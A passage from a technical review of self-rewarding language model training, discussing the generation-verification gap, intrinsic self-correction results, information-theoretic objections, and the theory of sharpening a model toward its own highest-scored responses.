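where the second term treats the losing answer as the winner. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = C$, with $m$ again measuring how far training has separated the two answers. With $C = 0.8$, the best separation is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO always benefits from more. With $C = 0.5$, the model learns nothing from the pair. Because $C$ is a single average for the whole round, it makes training more cautious overall but can't single out the doubtful pairs.

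For Llama 2, this caution mainly prevented damage. Ordinary self-rewarding lowered the score by nine points, while CREAM raised it by one. Training with an outside reward model, helped by the correct answers to the training questions, raised it by ten, so the model could improve much further, but its own rankings were too poor a guide. For Llama 3, the final score was 83.4 with the measured value of $C$ and 81.3 with a hand-picked constant, so measuring it helped.

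CREAM uses no outside judge, but it starts with about 3,400 human-written examples. Its prompts include the training questions for the five test sets, without their answers, so the model trains on the kind of question it is later tested on.

### Comparing steps instead of solutions

In mathematics, the process-based method of Zhang and colleagues has the judge compare two candidate steps, which is easier than grading a whole solution. When they tested GPT-4o as a judge, it agreed with people 88% of the time on comparing steps, but only 32% of the time on grading whole solutions.

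For each step, the model compares six candidates with one another. The candidate with the most wins becomes the preferred example in the preference pair and is also added to the solution, and the model continues from there.

Two of the six tests in the average are short competitions, where a few problems can shift the score by several points. On MATH, which is much larger, the 72-billion-parameter model gained only one point. Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to do unaided what it could already do with a search. Before the self-rewarding rounds, letting this model choose the best of six candidates at every step raised its average from 55.9% to 58.2%. After the rounds, it reached 60.6% without the search.

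This remedy relies most on outside help. The researchers trained a separate model to find good and bad steps, using PRM800K, a collection of human judgments of individual steps. OpenAI's o1 then wrote over 4,000 judgments with explanations for the seed data and divided about 29,000 existing solutions into steps.

### Is judging taught or elicited?

The process-based judge improved mostly through training on seed data from outside models. With three examples in its prompt, the 7-billion-parameter base model chose the better step 57.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92.8% after training on the seed data and was 92.2% after three rounds of self-rewarding. The correct choices in this test came from the same outside models as the seed data, so part of the gain may reflect learning their standards. But training on a few thousand examples could also have brought out an ability that the base model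 already had and didn't show when prompted.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, argue for elicitation. They asked Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, to answer a request and then predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give the answer. There were five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measured the accuracy of the predictions as

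$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{9}\right)^2$$

so that perfect predictions would give 1. With only a few examples in its prompt, the base model reached 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a set of prompts and rated responses, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three other sets.

These values are better than random guessing would give, but a model could also do fairly well by always predicting typical scores if most answers get similar ones. The researchers don't report that baseline. In two examples they print, the base model both times predicted scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2 for its own answer. One answer wrongly described the AK-47 as a rifle with its magazine behind the trigger, and the other gave poor advice on fixing a computer program. GPT-5.4 scored both at 2 or below for helpfulness and correctness. By the formula above, the predictions still get 0.39 and 0.47, although they reflect neither failure.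 Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but they show that a model can get a middling value without judging answers well.

To improve the predictions, the team alternated two kinds of training. In the reinforcement learning phase, the reward depended on the quality of the answer and the accuracy of the predicted scores. In the other phase, the model trained on the scores GPT-5.4 gave its answers, with the loss computed only on the score tokens. After 15 cycles, accuracy on HelpSteer2 had risen from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.68 for reinforcement learning alone on about 5,000 prompts. The predictions also moved closer to the scores of two judges not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the model had learned more than how GPT-5.4 scores answers.

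The training used only 160 different prompts, which makes elicitation more plausible. But the model went through them 15 times and wrote eight new answers to each prompt every time, for a total of about 19,200, and GPT-5.4 gave five scores to every correctly formatted answer. The model therefore received far more information about the judge than one might expect from 160 prompts. The training distilled GPT-5.4's judgments into the model, even though the model wrote the answers itself.

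The results most likely mean that a base model can already roughly judge quality, and that training teaches it a particular judge's scale and makes its scores less uniform. It is still unclear how much training improves the model's ability to tell good answers from bad. The study ran each condition once and didn't compare the predictions with human ratings. It also didn't test whether the model can rank several of its own answers to one prompt, which self-rewarding requires. A model could do well on average by predicting low scores for difficult prompts, even if it couldn't tell which of its answers to a given prompt is best.

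## Why a model may judge better than it answers

A model's grades can improve its answers only if the grades contain information that the answers alone do not. If a model approved its right and wrong answers equally often, it would gain nothing from training on the approved ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, in measurable terms.

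### Defining the gap

Take a prompt $x$ and the distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ from which the model samples its answers. The model judges each answer and gives it a weight $w(x, y)$, for instance 1 if it approves the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Keeping answers in proportion to these weights produces a new distribution:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, w(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, w(x, y')}$$

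Let $u(x, y)$ be the true quality of the answer, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The gap is the average improvement from keeping the favored answers:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}[u(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u(x, y)]\Big]$$

For a single prompt, the difference inside the brackets equals the covariance of $w$ and $u$ divided by the average weight. It is positive exactly when the model tends to give higher weights to its better answers to that prompt. Good judgment doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer, because there is nothing to choose between.

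Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges its own answers, approving 32 of the 40 right ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Keeping only the 56 approved answers raises accuracy from 40% to 57%.

On another question, the model is right 80 times out of 100. It approves 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Of the 95 approved answers, 80% are right, the same share as among all 100, so the gap is zero. A judge can therefore be useless for choosing between answers even when most of its verdicts are correct, as 77 of 100 are here, compared with 68 on the first question.

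In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three sizes of FLAN-T5, a Google model, write sentences using given words. People accepted 27%, 39% and 60% of the sentences, from the smallest model to the largest. When the models judged the sentences themselves, answering yes or no, they were right 42%, 54% and 66% of the time. The researchers conclude that evaluating is easier than generating, although a judge that always said no would have been right about 73% of the smallest model's sentences, compared with that model's 42%.

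In a more direct test, a model answered again whenever it rejected its first answer. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 57.2% on one set of logic puzzles but fell from 13.7% to 10.6% on a task about tracking shuffled objects.

### Three kinds of gap

There are different reasons why checking might be easier. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap:

- **Factual.** A model may recognize a fact that it cannot recall. To confirm that Paris is the capital of France, it only has to choose between yes and no, while to name the capital it has to find one word among many thousands.
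- **Computational.** Some problems take a long search to solve but little work to check. A completed Sudoku grid is an example, since one only needs to look for repeated numbers.
- **Aesthetic.** A model may prefer good prose that it could not have written. There is no agreed way to measure whether its preference is correct.

Most measurements of the gap between how well a model judges and how well it answers use mathematics, puzzles and facts, where researchers know the right answers. Self-rewarding on everyday requests depends largely on aesthetic judgments, so these measurements provide little direct evidence about it.

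### Measurements from 2024

Song and colleagues studied base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. The table shows results for Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

For the one-word verdict, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "Correct" and "Incorrect" and kept the top fifth of its answers. For the reasoned score, the model wrote a short justification and a score out of ten, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8. The relative gap is the improvement on each question divided by the improvement still possible, averaged over all questions.

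| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Gap, one-word verdict | Gap, reasoned score | Relative gap, reasoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0% |

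The smallest model did not improve from its own judgments, although it could solve some of the problems. For larger models, the results depended heavily on the method of checking. One-word verdicts gave the 7-billion-parameter model its biggest improvement but made the 14-billion-parameter model worse. Reasoned scores gave steadier results, but the gains were small.

Song and colleagues conclude that, with a suitable checking method, the relative gap grows steadily with pretraining compute. In this table it mostly grows, but it dips at 7 billion parameters. The gap in percentage points shows no such trend, and neither do the chat versions of Qwen-1.5.

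When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge increased the gap and a stronger writer reduced it, presumably because the stronger writer's mistakes were harder to spot. Different ways of checking also caught different errors. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

Most models couldn't check 4-by-4 Sudoku solutions well enough to benefit, even though checking one takes only a few simple comparisons. The exceptions were among the largest models. Qwen-2 72B, for example, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the solutions it approved were right. Even an easy check requires some ability to reason, and small models may have seen far less Sudoku checking than mathematics marking in their pretraining text.

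On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from web searches, there was hardly any gap. Accuracy ranged from 6% to 46% across models, while the gaps ranged from −2.3 to 0.8 points. Song and colleagues suggest that answering and checking such questions both depend on whether the model has learned the fact.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues found that a model's ability to judge answers can differ from its ability to give them. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and had other models write ten sentences stating each one. They then trained two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. The invented facts could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. The training text contained only statements, and the researchers tested whether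 the models could name the cure and whether they could judge if a proposed cure was right.

Every model got better at checking answers before it got better at producing them. For a while, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but could not name it. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the small models. The training loss fell smoothly the whole time, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

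The team then continued training the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models soon lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in larger models. A model may therefore recognize a fact both before it can recall it and after it no longer can.

Finally, the team took models that had learned the original answers and trained them on sentences rewritten with new ones. The models then gave the new answer but continued to approve the old one too. They still rejected false pairings with real diseases, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, so they were not approving everything. They probably kept approving the old answer because no training sentence stated that it was false. A self-rewarding model could therefore approve an outdated answer even after learning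 a newer one.

### GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger commercial models, using facts that receive different amounts of press coverage. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They also asked the models to judge true and altered versions of each fact.

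For old or obscure facts, the models could neither answer questions nor check answers. For somewhat better-covered facts, they could check more reliably than they could answer, and for the best-covered facts they could do both. These results fit the experiment with invented facts, though the researchers could only guess how often each fact had appeared in the training data.

On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half of the time. It approved 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it were right half of the time on every game and judged its own answers equally well, 87% of the answers it approved would be right, 37 points more than among all its answers. This estimate is almost certainly too high. The researchers made the false scores by changing the real ones by up to ten points, but a model already assigns a high probability to its own wrong answers, which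 should make them harder to reject. The model may also get half of the games right almost every time and the rest almost never, in which case answering repeatedly would help little.

Averages over the three subjects need similar care because guessing would get 50% of the judgments right. GPT 5.4 answered 45% of the questions correctly and judged 73% of the statements correctly. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest version, answered none of the questions correctly and judged 39% of the statements correctly. Davidson and colleagues' table lists this as a gap of 39 points, even though the model judged worse than guessing.

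GPT 5.4 recalled no more at medium reasoning effort than at low. It approved more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%).

The researchers also used weekly song charts to test whether these models approve outdated facts. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighboring week. GPT 5.4 confused the chart with earlier weeks more than with later ones, as one would expect if old facts persist. Gemini 3 Flash confused it about equally with both, which looks more like uncertainty about dates.

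### Do the two studies conflict?

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions, while Davidson and colleagues found a clear one. Davidson and colleagues explain this by saying that the gap exists only while a model has seen a fact often enough to recognize it but not often enough to recall it. On this view, the models Song and colleagues tested had seen the facts in Natural Questions so often that the gap had already closed. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that none of those models answered even half of the questions correctly. The explanation could still be true if the models knew some of the facts very well and the others not at all.

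A simpler explanation is that the two teams had models judge different things. Song and colleagues' models judged their own answers, while the later models mostly judged answers that the researchers supplied. A model that wrongly names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania is likely to approve that answer when asked to check it, even if it would reject Nairobi. Davidson and colleagues define a separate measure for judging one's own answers, but they leave tests of self-improvement to future work.

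The earlier result is limited because Song and colleagues report only one-word verdicts for Natural Questions, and such verdicts were unreliable in mathematics. But in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had newer models reason before each verdict and also found that checking helped less with factual knowledge than with mathematics and logic.

Models can recognize facts that they fail to recall, but self-rewarding training may rarely benefit from this. The model has to produce the correct answer in at least one of its samples and then score it above the wrong answers it gives most often. For some of the facts that Gekhman and colleagues tested, the correct answer never appeared in the samples.

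### Models that check while they answer

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of questions. They measured the gain from judging as the share of approved answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which reason at length before answering, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers but were much more useful as judges of models from other families. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more from judging themselves, so the upward trend that Song and colleagues saw in base models in 2024 did not continue in the strongest reasoning models.

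The researchers suspect that these models had already checked their work. They searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older families. Such phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but if it had already corrected the errors it could spot, it would find few more by checking again.

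Training the Qwen models to reason also made them more likely to approve their own wrong answers. In comparisons between different models, a judge accepted wrong solutions more often when they resembled what it would have written.

The size of the gap between judging and answering therefore depends on where answering ends and checking begins. When a reasoning model finds and fixes a mistake halfway through a solution, its answer becomes more accurate and the gap measured afterwards is smaller, because the model has already used information that a separate round of grading would have supplied.

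### Correcting an answer without help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their own mistakes on reasoning problems without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. One might expect better results from a model that can judge its own answers. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* traces much of the work on self-correction to the hypothesis that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them, and notes that recent negative results count against this hypothesis.

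A simple calculation shows what should happen if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $a$, approves right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, and replaces every answer it rejects with a fresh attempt. Its accuracy changes by

$$a(1 - a)(t - f)$$

With the numbers from the first example above ($a = 0.4$, $t = 0.8$, $f = 0.4$), accuracy rises from 40% to almost 50%. Any judge that approves right answers more often than wrong ones raises accuracy, as long as the second attempt is as good as the first. So when self-correction fails, either the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or seeing its old answer makes the new one worse than a fresh attempt.

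Finding an error seems to be a large part of the difficulty of correcting it. *AhaPro* (2026) cites work in which models corrected their reasoning better once they knew where the mistake was. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites evidence that models often miss their own mistakes in multi-step problems.

More recent results are less negative, particularly for answers that are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review and revise their answers without outside information. The table gives some results. SAT problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions. The last two columns give shares of all questions.

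| Model | Test | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Mistral Large | HLE, multiple choice | 9.5% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, multiple choice | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

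On SAT problems, the models corrected many wrong answers and changed very few right ones to wrong. One would expect this from a computational gap, since a model can test its proposed values against the formula. On the multiple-choice tests, corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. Mistral Large gained three points on HLE but changed almost two thirds of its originally correct answers. Its starting score was so low that changing answers more or less at random could also have raised it.

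Among the tasks in BBEH, self-correction helped more on those whose answers two other models had rated as easier to verify. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with answering the question again, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt.

Small models can struggle even with a lot of help. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic questions. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer, asked it to write a hint that did not give the answer away, and then had it try the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

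The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so they could not lose any right answers, and some of the gain may be luck. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails with the correct answer in view would also fail without it. That goes a little too far, because writing a useful hint is a different skill from noticing a mistake. A model could recognize that its answer was wrong, which is all that self-reward requires, without being able to explain how to get it right.

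## How training on self-reward can help without new information

A model that judges answers better than it writes them can learn from its own grades. But the same weights produce both the grades and the answers, so it isn't obvious how training on the grades could give the model anything it didn't already have.

### The data-processing objection

The objection rests on a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $M$ a trained model, and $M'$ the same model after training on its own output. The mutual information $I(W; M)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $M$ reduces one's uncertainty about $W$. If $M'$ depends on the world only through $M$, then

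$$I(W; M') \leq I(W; M)$$

A model whose pretraining ended before a lottery draw cannot learn the winning numbers by writing a thousand reports of them, grading the reports itself and training on the best.

The inequality applies only if no other information about the world enters the process. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls such a process information-closed. Random sampling keeps it closed because random numbers contain no information about the world, but an outside verifier or environment adds some. The original self-rewarding experiment was not completely closed, since other models wrote the prompts and helped decide when to stop, but the little information they added seems insufficient to explain the whole improvement.

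Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) reply in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain is computational. They argue that the model already has "hidden knowledge" that is hard to get at, and that self-training makes it easier to use. The inequality measures information, not the computation needed to use it. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but recovering them can take longer than anyone can wait.

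Sceptics of self-improvement can accept that more computation can make fixed information more accessible. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), whose subtitle calls self-improvement "not near" without other methods, grants this and denies only that computation can produce information about the outside world from nothing.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the usual measures of information are wrong for a learner with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It started with only the rules, which are short and already determine the best moves, so by the usual measures it gained almost no information from training.

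They also trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells, each on or off. With one rule, the models quickly learned a repeating pattern. With another, the results looked like noise and the models had nothing to learn. With a third, the models improved slowly as they learned complicated but partly predictable structure. Computation alone can therefore produce data worth learning from, though it often doesn't.

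So a model can't learn new facts about the outside world from a closed process, but the inequality doesn't rule out learning new skills. AlphaZero had one advantage over a model that grades its own essays, because the rules of the game determined who had won.

### Finding hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues measured hidden knowledge by comparing different ways of scoring a model's answers. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often a score ranked the right one higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations does better than any score based on its output probabilities. In the three models they tested, the internal score had an average relative advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

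One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. Ranking the answers by probability put the right one first in three of eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true put the right one first in five, and the classifier that read the model's activations did so in all eight.

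That classifier had trained on labeled answers to other questions, so its score was not purely a self-reward. Without such labels, a model has to rely on weaker signals such as its own probabilities, which do little to identify correct answers about obscure facts. When the researchers took the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy was 22.3%, versus 21.2% for greedy decoding. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have given 44.3%.

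### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this kind of training "sharpening". It shifts a model's probability toward the responses the model already scores highest. The score can be any self-reward, including a grade the model writes when prompted. Most of their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the log-probability of the whole response.

A model may need training to give its own most probable response, because it writes one token at a time and can easily miss that response. For example, a model might begin its answer with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A it splits evenly among three different answers, and after B it always gives the same one. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with an answer that has a probability of 20%, although the answer beginning with B has a probability of 40%. In general, finding the most probable response is NP-hard, so no known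 method is fast in every case. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, however, so a model can learn from scoring its own responses.

The best sharpened model follows from the objective used in RLHF, with the self-reward $r$ in place of a reward model. For any distribution $q$ over responses and the starting model $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q}{\pi\, e^{r/\beta}}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

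where $\pi^* = \pi\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, the best choice is $q = \pi^*$. If the self-reward is $\log \pi$, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is $\pi^{1/\beta}$, and

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results:

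| Answer | Before | Squared | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The arithmetic is the same whichever answer is right. If A is right, accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, and if B is right, it falls from 30% to 24%. In the Volvo example, "BMW" started 63 times as probable as "Volvo", and one such round would make it about 4,000 times as probable.

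Unlike log-probability, a grade can change the order of the responses. If the model gave B a grade of 4 and the others a 3, the same formula with $\beta = 1$ would raise B to 54% and make it the most likely response. Results about log-probability therefore don't automatically apply to models that write grades.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, worked out exactly when this kind of sharpening helps. Write $\alpha$ for the exponent $1 + 1/\beta$, $\pi_\alpha$ for the sharpened model, and $u$ for the true quality of a response. For a single prompt,

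$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}(u, \log \pi)$$

A little more sharpening improves the answers if the better ones also tend to be the more probable ones. This covariance is taken over the sharpened model's answers, so it can change sign as sharpening continues. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 25%, one common wrong answer has 30%, and 45 other wrong answers have 1% each. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises the right answer to 40%, because the 45 rare answers almost vanish. Raising them to the 10th power instead lowers it to 14%, because the common wrong answer dominates. A self-trained model can therefore improve for a while and then get worse, even though the reward never changed.

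### Why the starting model's coverage matters

Huang and colleagues analyze two ways to sharpen a model. In the fine-tuning version, the model generates $N$ responses to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest self-reward. With the three answers in the table and $N = 4$, it trains on A unless none of the four samples is A, so A makes up about 94% of the training data.

Like DPO, the reinforcement-learning version trains on pairs of responses, but it also uses the size of the difference in their self-rewards. Training adjusts the model until $\beta$ times the change in the pair's log-probability ratio equals that difference. A starts out 2.5 times as probable as C, so with $\beta = 1$ the target ratio is $2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$.

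Both versions depend on coverage. If $y^*(x)$ is the starting model's most probable response to prompt $x$, the coverage coefficient is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the average number of samples needed to draw that response once, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. For answer A it is 2. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, it is about 38,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs samples in proportion to $C$. The fine-tuning version comes close to this limit.

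The figure of 38,000 is too pessimistic for most purposes, because a response with slightly different wording usually works just as well. Huang and colleagues prove weaker requirements for a model that only has to find a nearly optimal response. Sharpening also doesn't have to put all the probability on the best response. Once that response has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding will find it.

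Reinforcement learning can sometimes work without good coverage if it gives the model a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses. In the clearest case the researchers study, a response's score is a weighted sum of known features. Trying poor responses then reveals which features matter, which helps the model find good responses it would almost never have sampled. The proof depends on this kind of structure, and they did not test the version with the exploration bonus on a real language model.

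Coverage in this sense concerns the response the model itself scores highest, which may be wrong. If it is, good coverage only makes the model learn the error faster.

### Sharpening in practice

Huang and colleagues first tested sharpening without any training. Seven models answered questions from six sets covering mathematics, logic and college science, and the researchers kept the most probable of 50 responses to each question. This method beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and question set, but beat greedy decoding for only some. Right answers tended to be more probable than wrong ones throughout, as the covariance condition requires.

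The failures had two causes. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a useful guide. The method could also favor short answers that skipped the reasoning, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. This happened with GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. Dividing the log-probability by the length, or taking the most common final answer, generally worked better.

With 50 samples per question, nearly every model answered most questions correctly at least once. This is weaker evidence of good coverage than it seems, because several of the question sets were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 guesses would almost always include the right answer.

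The team then fine-tuned models on their own most probable responses, for four combinations of model and task that had looked promising. Compared with greedy decoding from the starting model, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved by 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K. Mistral 7B improved by 9% on MATH, though with a large margin of error. These figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because the researchers reported results from the best saved copy of the model in each training run.

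Tomihari and Sato give a fuller comparison, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and 500 problems from MATH. They used power sampling, a slow method by Karan and Du that repeatedly revises a response to approximate the sharpened distribution, with $\alpha = 4$. They then fine-tuned the model on power samples for 500 other problems. Sampling at low temperature is an approximation that takes much less computation. It raises each token's probability to the same power without considering which tokens might follow.

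| Model | How it answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary sampling | 50.8% |
| Base | Low temperature | 68.3% |
| Base | Power sampling | 71.4% |
| After self-training | Ordinary sampling | 64.3% |
| After self-training | Low temperature | 72.2% |

Training added more than 13 points under ordinary sampling, but lowering the base model's temperature, without any training, added more than 17. When both models used a low temperature, the trained model led by about four points. Its lead shrank to about one point (76.8% versus 75.6%) when the researchers took the most probable of four low-temperature answers from each model. The base model could therefore achieve nearly all of the improvement with a few extra samples, so this is a fairly clear case of elicitation.

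As a control, they applied power sampling to a network with random weights. The sampled responses had higher probability under the network, but accuracy stayed at zero.

### Does a poor start stop mattering?

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu and colleagues extend the theory to repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes pairs of responses, scores them by its current log-probability and trains with the reinforcement-learning version of sharpening. Their main quantity is the policy condition number,

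$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

which is the coverage coefficient of the model after round $t$. A value of 1 means that the model is certain of its preferred response to every prompt. With perfect training and $\beta = 1$, answer A from the table would go from 50% to 66%, 87% and 98% over three rounds, and the condition number would fall from 2 to about 1.02.

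Real training has a limited number $n$ of examples. Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure on any prompt where the new model gives its preferred response a probability of one half or less. For a single round in the hardest case, they put the failure rate at no less than roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between. One round may then be of little use if the starting model is very unsure of itself. As worded, though, this can't hold for every method. A model trained to answer "yes" to everything would be perfectly confident and would never fail. The similar bound by Huang and colleagues avoids the problem by requiring confidence in the response that the starting model preferred.

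The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its preferred response a probability of at most $1 - \delta$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\frac{S + F_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad F_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1 + \sqrt{nc})^{(1-T)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its preferred response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its first and second choices. The term $F_T$ contains the starting model's condition number and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude from this that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

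The conclusion doesn't follow, because the starting model also affects $S$, which doesn't shrink. The minimum $c$ includes round zero, so the starting model gives its preferred response a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt, and $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that doesn't, and even infinitely many rounds can at most halve the one-round bound. A very unsure starting model makes $c$ small, which keeps the bound high no matter how many rounds follow. The paper's estimate of the number of rounds needed to remove the starting model's influence is proportional to $\log(c\kappa_0)$, which is never positive. Repeated rounds may still help a poor model in practice, but this theorem doesn't show it.

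Even a corrected theorem would guarantee only that the model is confident in whatever response it ends up preferring, which is little evidence that the response is good. A model that is certain the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma, meets this guarantee perfectly. The theorem also applies only to log-probability rewards, not to the written grades that Yuan and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues note that experiments with self-rewarding show early gains that later level off, as their theory would predict. But gains can level off for other reasons, such as winning and losing answers becoming too alike.

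### Coherence between answers

Sharpening treats each question separately, so it doesn't account for what the answer to one question implies about another. Suppose a model tends to name Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital but also answers that the country's parliament sits in Dodoma. Each answer may be the most probable one for its question, even though a country's parliament usually sits in its capital.

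Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose that several methods of self-improvement work by making answers fit together. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ to questions $q_1, \dots, q_k$ as the log-probability of giving all of them in sequence:

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log_2 \pi(a_i \mid q_i, \text{ earlier questions and answers})$$

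In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use it on neither and divide evenly among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise for fries by the same margin. But only 17.5% of people combine mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

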